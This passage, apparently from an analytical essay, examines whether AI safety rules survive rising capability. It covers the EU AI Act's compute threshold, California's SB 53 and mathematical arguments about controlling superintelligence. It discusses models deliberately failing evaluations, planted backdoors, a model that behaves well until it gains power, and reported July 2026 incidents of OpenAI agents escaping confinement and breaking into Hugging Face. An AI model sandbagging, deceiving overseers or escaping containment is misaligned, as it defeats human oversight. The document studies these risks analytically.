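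Using the method in a safety framework poses two further problems. The strongest model has only weaker critics, so its mistakes are the most likely to go unnoticed. The scores also compare models with one another, whereas a capability threshold must be defined by what a model can do in the world. Evaluators would need to connect the scores to real-world capabilities, perhaps by including tasks whose practical importance they already know.

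The method also does not solve the problem of evaluation awareness. If a capable model gave wrong answers on purpose, its critics would identify real errors, the judges would correctly confirm them, and the resulting low score would understate the model's ability.

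## The EU AI Act's computing-power threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computing power used in training to identify the general-purpose models that need the closest scrutiny. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A model may hide an ability by failing tests on purpose, but it can't change how much computing power its developer used to train it.

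*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 AI chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips would need a year to cross the threshold.

The threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so models trained with the threshold amount become more capable over time. Researchers can roughly estimate how fast this makes the threshold out of date, whereas most of the assumptions in company frameworks fail at times nobody can predict.

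### What the threshold triggers

A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have them once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the company offering the model can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision.

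A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model, and the computers that hold it, from attack. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order companies to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

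Heim and Koessler give several reasons for measuring computing power instead of capability. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, whereas capability can be tested only once a model exists. The companies that rent out the chips could confirm the figure without seeing any trade secrets. Using less computing power to stay under the threshold usually makes the model worse, which discourages evasion. Computing power also rises with spending, so the threshold keeps small firms and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million, counting only the rental of chips for the final training run, while the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate of tens of millions of euros.

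The Commission says the 10²⁵ threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. In mid-2024 it roughly did, since only a handful, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, had probably passed it. But nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that level, and *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that no government using such a threshold has justified its choice.

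### How the stand-in weakens

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 takes 10²⁵ / gᵗ operations t years later.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the slower rate, a developer in 2026 could match a model trained at the threshold in 2023 with 1/27 of the computing power, and at the faster rate with less than 1/200.

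These rates are rough estimates. Threefold is close to the figure in Anthropic's 2024 policy for better algorithms alone, and including the policy's estimate for improvements made after training would raise it to more than eightfold. Differences compound, so doubling the yearly rate cuts the estimated computing requirement after three years to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. Heim and Koessler also note that few papers have measured efficiency gains and that researchers disagree about which kind of performance to hold constant. A new method might cut the computing needed to predict text by two thirds but reduce it much less for finding software flaws, the sort of ability safety rules are meant to cover.

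Hooker supports the same point with results from a public leaderboard. Over about two years, the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 39 to 77 percent. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because training compute also depends on the amount of text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computing as a large one trained on less.

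The threshold also excludes computing done after training, such as when a model reasons at length before it answers, or writes many answers and picks the best. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques improve performance as much as multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. The threshold falls inside that range, but only the original 10²⁴ operations would count towards it.

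Heim and Koessler reply that these techniques should seldom let a small model overtake one trained with far more computing, because they also improve the largest models. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord adds that the gains level off. A model like GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of most of the computing if it had 100,000 times as much per task. But Ord still considers extra computing per task a big challenge for compute thresholds, because a rule that covered the computing used to run a model would depend on what each customer does with the model as well as on the model itself.

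Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and more capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had defended thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models were consistently those trained with the most computing power. The estimate comes from outside OpenAI and may be wrong. Both models were also probably well above the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, so the Act would still have covered them. But computing power can rank models wrongly, which matters most for models close to the threshold.

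Developers can also transfer capability from a larger model to a smaller one through distillation, in which the smaller model learns from the larger one's answers. The smaller model may stay below a threshold that the larger one exceeded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways around thresholds, along with fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the main stage of training.

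One of the Act's recitals counts the computing power used for synthetic data and fine-tuning before release towards the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding such work because it used little computing power at the time and was hard to track. The recital's approach probably suits current training better, since companies such as OpenAI now treat reinforcement learning as a major stage of it.

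### Raising the threshold or lowering it

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which doesn't require new legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

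This revision rule is fast by legal standards, but it doesn't specify whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. The Commission would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient if it wanted to keep covering models as capable as those of 2023, but raise it if it wanted to keep singling out the most advanced models. The computing used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. If that growth continued and efficiency improved threefold a year, the two aims would require very different thresholds in 2026.

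| Aim | Threshold in 2023 | Threshold in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the same capability | 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Cover the same position relative to the leading models | 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

The second number is about 1,700 times the first. Heim and Koessler think the Act's wording supports raising the threshold, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no date for the comparison.

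Another reason to raise the threshold is the workload, which could strain regulators. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with more crossing each year than the year before. But a model able to help make a weapon doesn't become safer when a stronger one appears. If the Commission raised the threshold in step with the leading models, the rule would stay accurate by its own definition while more and more dangerous models fell outside it. The threshold could safely rise if society learned to cope with those older abilities, for example by fixing the software flaws they exploit. Heim and Koessler criticise the Act for not requiring the Commission to take this into account.

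### Powers that don't depend on the number

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the Union have registered to use the model.

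*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3, a biological model that works with protein sequences, as a candidate for designation. Its developers trained it with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Compute thresholds suit biology poorly because specialised models need far less computing than general ones. Designation applies only to general-purpose models, however, and whether ESM3 qualifies as one is open to dispute.

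A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. Before the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in 2026, it had to spot unlisted dangerous models without this help, which the Act had planned for. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists classifying models among the members' tasks. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November.

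The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, sets out the duties in detail. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories with systemic-risk models must write a safety framework and reassess it at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. The Act also requires the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, to encourage reviews of the Code. The Code can therefore change while the threshold stays the same, and companies can update their frameworks without waiting for the Code to be revised.

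The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines the part of the Code that requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that this management works. These duties don't mention any level of capability, and a company needs to know who is responsible for a risk however capable its models are, so the duties should age more slowly than the computing-power threshold.

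As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold, designated any model below it, or replaced the 2025 Code. Lawmakers amended the Act that year through the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left the threshold unchanged.

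In late August, the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act, some of which concerned safety, security and outside evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These requests depend on what companies have done and what they know, so an outdated threshold doesn't make them less useful.

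### California's yearly review

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than the EU's. A 2023 American executive order used the same number. The California law requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
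| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The state legislature |
| When someone must consider a change | When necessary | Every year, from 1 January 2027 |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | No comparable power |

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, so it reviews them even when no one is pressing for a change. But the department can only advise, and legislators may ignore it. The European Commission can act on its own but has no deadline. A law that required a yearly review and let the reviewing body make the change itself would have a stronger revision rule than either.

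California's higher threshold leaves it less room for error. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when the law was signed would take about 10²⁵ by late 2027. By then, the state would have had one or two reviews in which to notice the change.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement

Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the pacing problem. In 2011, Gary Marchant argued that it arises because many laws assume that technology stands still and because the institutions that could update them are becoming slower. The AI Act's history is a fair test of both explanations.

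| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 4 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4 years 4 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 4 months |

The first cause fits the original draft well. The Commission sorted AI systems by intended use, which makes sense for a program that screens job applicants but not for a model with thousands of uses. The draft omitted general-purpose models, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that Parliament and the member states added a chapter on them during negotiations.

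That addition is evidence against the second cause, because lawmakers recognised a new kind of system and rewrote the bill before it passed. They also moved quickly on the Digital Omnibus, which mostly gave companies more time to comply. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it took effect the following July, which is fast for European legislation.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. By then, the Commission still had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the Code instead, but Parliament's researchers note that only an official standard gives a company the legal presumption that it complies.

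Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, 32 months before the Commission could enforce the duties attached to it. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would have fallen about 19-fold in that time. The duties took effect a year before enforcement began, and METR's time horizon would have doubled three times in that year if it doubled every four months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

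According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argues that the Act can keep pace because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and the Commission can draw on its 60 experts. Her argument is reasonable, since a duty to assess systemic risks applies even to a danger that nobody had thought of in 2023. There was a long delay before the law could be enforced, but its broad duties were not necessarily obsolete by then. The computing-power threshold is the part of the Act most exposed to the pacing problem.

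### A filter and the models it misses

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold mainly by arguing that it doesn't have to track danger closely, because it is only used to choose which models to examine. They say capability tests and risk assessments should then determine what protections a model needs. Hooker considers the link between computing power and risk too uncertain and changeable even for choosing which models to examine. Bank regulators face a similar choice between crude limits and detailed measures of risk.

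The defence works well for models that the filter catches by mistake. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and can then contest the model's status. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for rules about process, such as a duty to register a model, because registering a model unnecessarily does little harm and gives the government a much better view of the field. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), however, argues that computing power is too poor a guide to decide whether a company may go ahead with something dangerous. The Act uses the threshold as somewhat more than a filter, since crossing it also brings a duty to reduce risks, but Heim and Koessler think the Code can match those measures to what the tests find.

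Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than flagging a harmless one, because a model below the threshold never undergoes the tests that would reveal the error. Such misses become more common as models need less computing power to reach the same abilities. The best counterargument is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, so regulators get a warning before those abilities spread.

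Suppose a new ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency triples each year, another developer could reproduce the ability with 10²⁵ operations after about 25 months. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, that falls to about 15 months. Distillation could shorten this warning period considerably. During it, the Commission could lower the threshold, designate particular models or help the likely victims prepare. The defence therefore depends on the Commission using powers it has not yet used.

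Hooker's alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The workload would stay manageable, and officials wouldn't have to keep revising the threshold. The EU already defines the risk of poverty this way, as an income below 60 percent of the median, so the line moves as incomes do. But if every model released in a year could help an attacker, regulators would still examine only 5 to 10 percent of them. The index would also need capability tests, which saturate and which a model might fail on purpose. Computing power is a cruder measure, but it doesn't have either of those weaknesses.

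The threshold depends on honest reporting. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies report about themselves, including how much computing they used. They want the EU to be able to check those reports. Checking computing use would be easier than checking a model's abilities, because there are records of chips and electricity outside the company.

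Hooker described the threshold's failure in the month before the Act entered into force, and the Act itself lists improving algorithms as a reason to change the number. This is good evidence that assumptions go out of date but people can update them. It is weaker evidence that updates come too slowly, because the Commission could have changed the threshold and may not have seen a need to. The models that caused alarm in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, almost certainly used far more operations than the threshold of 10²⁵.

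The Commission can't easily tell whether a model below the threshold already has a dangerous ability, because the Act doesn't require anyone to test such models for systemic risks. Officials may first hear of the ability from a volunteer who tested the model or from a victim.

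## General proofs that a weaker party cannot control a stronger one

Each failure described so far came from a particular rule, and a better rule might have avoided it. But some researchers argue that beyond a certain level of capability no rule could work, because the guarantees people want are mathematically impossible. If they are right, revising a framework can only delay its failure.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known argument of this kind. It argues that "total containment" of a superintelligence, a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, is impossible in principle. The proof extends Alan Turing's 1936 result about ordinary computer programs.

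### The halting problem

Anyone can see that a program that counts to ten will stop and that one that counts upwards without limit will not. A harder case is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that no such number exists. Until somebody proves or refutes it, nobody can say whether the program will stop.

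Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will finish and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. This does not rule out proving that many individual programs finish.

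### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker, which reports for every program and input whether running the program on that input will harm people. A controller then blocks the harmful runs and allows the rest. They prove that such a checker would also solve the halting problem.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
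3. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T finishes.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
5. The checker has therefore solved the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, no perfect harm-checker exists.

If T is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the checker would have to settle the conjecture. The reasoning so far is sound, but a conclusion about superintelligence requires several more steps.

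| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| No program can tell, for every program and input, whether it finishes | Turing's theorem |
| No program can tell, for every program and input, whether it harms people | Theorem, by the steps above |
| A superintelligence could run any program on any input, and could harm people | Explicit assumption |
| It would actually run something like HaltHarm when the input called for it | Needed, but not argued |
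| Limiting it to programs that people can check would make it useless for the hardest problems | Assertion |

In the fourth step, Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine, able to work through any program. But people don't work through programs at random, and being able to run HaltHarm doesn't imply being disposed to run it.

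### Accepting only what can be shown to be safe

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at Cambridge, made a similar point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers want to check one particular program, and they can write it to be easy to check. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, agrees about the scope of the result, writing in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their claim "only for arbitrary programs".

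Some later work still blurs this distinction. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from theorems by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Most programming languages are expressive enough for Turing's theorem to apply to them, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, as CSER points out.

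Designers can therefore use a cautious checker, which allows a program only if it can show that the program is safe.

| Program | Perfect checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a greeting and stops | Allow | Allow |
| Deletes every file | Block | Block |
| Searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, then deletes every file | Allow if the conjecture is true, block if it is false | Block |

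The cautious checker never lets a harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones. In the terms of *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a harmless program that it blocks is safe but not trusted, because the available tools cannot establish its safety. The Linux operating system uses this approach for small programs that users load into its core. Its verifier admits a program only if it can establish that the program will finish and use only permitted memory, so it rejects some harmless ones.

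The theorem also doesn't cover checkers that are occasionally wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that, in the best case, people must accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. The 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, lacked this concession and called containment itself impossible, without the word "total". The Max Planck Society also left out the qualification when it publicized the later paper under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Safety frameworks generally promise low risk, not zero risk, so a theorem about perfect checkers doesn't make them invalid. Small error rates can still add up. A checker that wrongly allows an average of one in every million harmful actions has a 63 percent chance of allowing at least one over a million attempts.

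The proof's main weakness as support for the argument from capability is that it doesn't depend on one party being cleverer than the other. It applies to every checker, including a superintelligent one, and to programs far simpler than any AI model. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. In 2021, nobody knew whether the record holder with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, could be beaten. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that it couldn't. No method works for machines of every size, but people can settle particular sizes, with more effort as the machines get larger. The theorem has applied to all software since the first computers, so it doesn't start to apply only when systems become more capable.

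### Whether useful systems can pass

Alfonseca and colleagues expect a cautious checker to reject every AI system worth building, which would make it little help. Engineers have proved the safety of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that an AI could outdo people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary. Neither side has a proof, because the disagreement is about engineering.

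*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from parts with proven properties and ensuring that it always stops. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer. In principle, somebody could check it by trying every input. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), counts 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. For prompts of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, that is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, which is too many for anyone to try.

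Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter in which a second program judges each output and the system replaces any that fails with a harmless dummy answer. Whatever the network has learned, the combined system can't produce an output that the judge rejects. The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is writing the judge. If a system is more capable than its designers, they must write a program that detects harm in outputs they may not understand. The guarantee also covers only single outputs. If a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, the agent may never stop, and a series of acceptable outputs may together cause harm. A fixed limit on the number of steps ensures that the agent stops but rules out longer tasks.

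Critics reply that trained networks rarely have the structure that proofs require. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about claims that mathematical proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A proof about effects in the world needs an exact description of the world, and *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that biology is far from providing one. The speaker favours using AI to write verified software but calls it "uncompetitive" to do this instead of building general AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Limitations* paper, a defender of proofs answered that designers need to build systems whose safety they can verify and that more powerful adversaries may soon make this necessary, though he expected the transition to be very hard. A developer who accepted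 only provable systems today would give up most of what general-purpose models can do, while rivals might not accept the same limit.

A proof can also stop applying when the system changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He adds that a more capable supervisor wouldn't help, because nobody could certify the supervisor either. These results again concern all systems at once, so a developer can still forbid self-modification or check each new version separately, much as frameworks already require new tests for new models. That works if each check is feasible and the system can't change itself unnoticed.

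### Predicting a better player

The argument from chess does depend on a gap in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that anyone who could predict every move of a much better player could play equally well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, but can predict losing. On the Elo scale that chess federations use, the ratings alone are enough to estimate that a player with a 400-point lead will score about 91 percent of the available points.

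People who can't predict what a more capable system will do can still expect a good result if they know what it is trying to achieve and approve of it. A patient, for example, expects a good result from a surgeon without being able to predict each cut. If the system's aims conflict with theirs, then by the same reasoning they should expect to lose. Some predictions hold whatever the system's aims are. In chess, a bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, however skilled the player, because the rules don't allow it. Limits on what an AI system can do support similar predictions, as long as the system can't get around them.

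Yampolskiy draws a broader conclusion, which he calls unpredictability. He argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. Read strictly, this repeats the chess argument and nearly follows from the definition of a better decision-maker. People may still be able to predict many of the system's actions or rule some out.

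Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced AI before they appear. He defines monitorability formally, but his arguments are largely informal, and he introduces them by calling such monitoring "likely to be impossible". He notes that people react more slowly than machines, that large models turn out to have skills nobody tested for, and that a system might cooperate until it is strong enough to turn against its operators. These are good reasons to expect monitoring to be difficult, but they don't prove that it must fail.

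One of Yampolskiy's arguments does draw on a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can plant a hidden trigger in a model that no efficient test will find without the right key. Because that result concerns sabotage, it gives more reason to distrust a model from an untrusted source than for developers to distrust every model they train themselves. Yampolskiy's definition also concerns predicting abilities in advance. Catching a harmful action once it has begun can be easier, as OpenAI's September 2026 incident showed.

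### Counting disturbances and responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, stated a condition for control in the 1950s that compares the resources of the two sides. His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator that tries to keep outcomes within limits while disturbances push them around. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then:

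number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

With 20 disturbances and 4 responses, the regulator can't limit the outcomes to fewer than 5. It must choose one of the 4 responses for each disturbance, so it must use at least one response for 5 or more disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome. If only one outcome is safe, each response can produce it for at most one disturbance, so at least 16 of the 20 disturbances lead to unsafe outcomes.

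For AI oversight, the disturbances are the things a system might do, and the responses are the countermeasures available to its overseers.

| Situation | Disturbances | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| The system gains new abilities | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| The overseers double their responses too | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| The designers restrict the original system | 4 | 4 | 1 |

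Ashby's law fits the argument from capability better than the containment proof does, because under the law control gets harder as the system gains options that its overseers can't match. But the law assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes, which is often false in practice. Cutting the power has the same result whatever a program was about to do, so this one response can handle thousands of disturbances. The law also covers only the number of possible outcomes, not how bad they are, and several possible outcomes need no further control if all of them are harmless.

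Designers can also reduce the number of disturbances, as in the last row. A model that may only answer yes or no presents its overseers with far fewer disturbances than one with a browser and a bank account, but is also less useful. The restriction has to work in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI thought it had confined its agents, but they got out, and its staff faced disturbances they had assumed were impossible.

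### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, claims that growing capability itself puts safety guarantees out of reach. It presents five impossibility results and argues from both rising safety requirements and the difficulty of checking whether a system meets them.

The requirements rise because a more capable system could do more damage. Suppose society accepts an average of 0.01 deaths a year from a system. If one failure would kill 1,000 people, the system may fail once in 100,000 years. If one failure would kill a million, it may fail once in 100 million years. Yao concludes that the tolerable error approaches zero as capability grows without limit. Yao's proof sketch reaches this result by letting the potential damage grow without limit too. A falling tolerance alone would not be enough, since a tolerance of 1 percent plus 1/C, for example, keeps falling as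 capability C grows but never drops below 1 percent. Any actual system can do only finite damage, so its tolerable error rate is small but positive.

Yao argues that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete. For such problems, a single counterexample shows that a system is unsafe and can be confirmed quickly, but no known method can always quickly establish that there are none. A system with only 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible input combinations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

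This result describes the worst case, and Yao counts a system as safe only if somebody has proved it harmless for every possible input. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, shares much of Yao's pessimism but cautions that such results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling and chip-design problems that are just as hard in the worst case, because real instances have structure that makes them easier. Nobody knows how much of that structure large trained networks have, and a system that hid its flaws might be close to the worst case.

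Yao also claims that safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But developers don't pick systems at random. Anyone can write down the number one half, even though a number picked at random between 0 and 1 will almost certainly not equal it.

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that a check can have any two of three properties, but not all three. It can be sound (never wrong), general (valid for all inputs) or tractable (reasonably quick). Exhaustive checking is sound and general but far too slow. Checking a limited range of inputs can be sound and quick, but gives no assurance outside that range. Scoring every answer with a learned model of human preferences is general and quick but sometimes wrong.

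Statistical testing cannot provide certainty, and it requires many tests when the stakes are high. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. For dangerous systems, the number of tests required is a bigger obstacle in practice than the worst-case theorem.

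### Tests that fit many goals

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no amount of testing can reveal what a model has learned. His Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises a proof from his paper in *AI & Society*. A model might have learned to tell people the truth, or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity on some future date and then to lie. Every test result before that date fits both rules equally well, and there are infinitely many such rules. Arvan concludes that safety tests can at best create an illusion of safety.

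He is right that finite evidence always fits many rules, which philosophers call underdetermination. But rules that fit it equally well need not be equally likely. Suppose a developer starts with the beliefs in the second column, and the model then passes ten tests.

| What the model has learned | Probability before testing | Chance of passing all ten tests | Probability after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
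| To behave well everywhere | 90% | 100% | 98.9% |
| To misbehave half the time | 9% | About 0.1% | About 0.01% |
| To behave well only until it gains power | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

The tests almost rule out the erratic model but do nothing to rule out the patient deceiver, and a million more tests of the same kind wouldn't either. This supports the claim that designers may be unable to tell when an assumption has failed. Capability also matters, because a model that can detect tests might carry out this strategy, which a weak model could hardly do.

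To lower the last figure, developers need other evidence, such as signs of deception inside the model or knowledge of how training shapes its goals. Arvan replies that studies of a model's inner workings also cover only a tiny fraction of the situations it could meet. Agarwal adds that networks with different internals can behave identically, and shows that swapping neurons within a layer changes a network's internal activity but not its outputs. But two networks that give the same output for every input are equally safe to use. The dangerous case is two networks that agree in every test but differ elsewhere, and inspecting their internals might reveal the difference.

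Arvan proposes treating AI as societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. Deterrence works only if people can predict how a system will respond to rewards and penalties. If his argument shows that safety testing cannot work, it shows the same of deterrence, because a system's past responses to penalties also fit infinitely many rules, including one under which it obeys only until it no longer has to.

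## Proof checkers that verify mathematics they could not produce

The impossibility proofs mostly concern an overseer who has to judge a system unaided. Judging it is easier if the system must supply evidence for its answer, because checking evidence often takes much less skill than finding it. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes some searching.

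The strongest argument that a safety framework can remain valid for systems more capable than its designers rests on the difference between checking a proof and finding one. If a check works equally well no matter who produced the answer, a more capable system doesn't weaken it.

### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple example involving matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, by the ordinary method takes 1,000³, or a billion, multiplications of single numbers. Suppose an untrusted machine returns a matrix C as the product AB. Freivalds's test checks this result in four steps.

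1. Choose a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so the test takes about three million. A correct C always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time.

For example, let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B be the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the machine returns 51 instead of 50.

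| Random list r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
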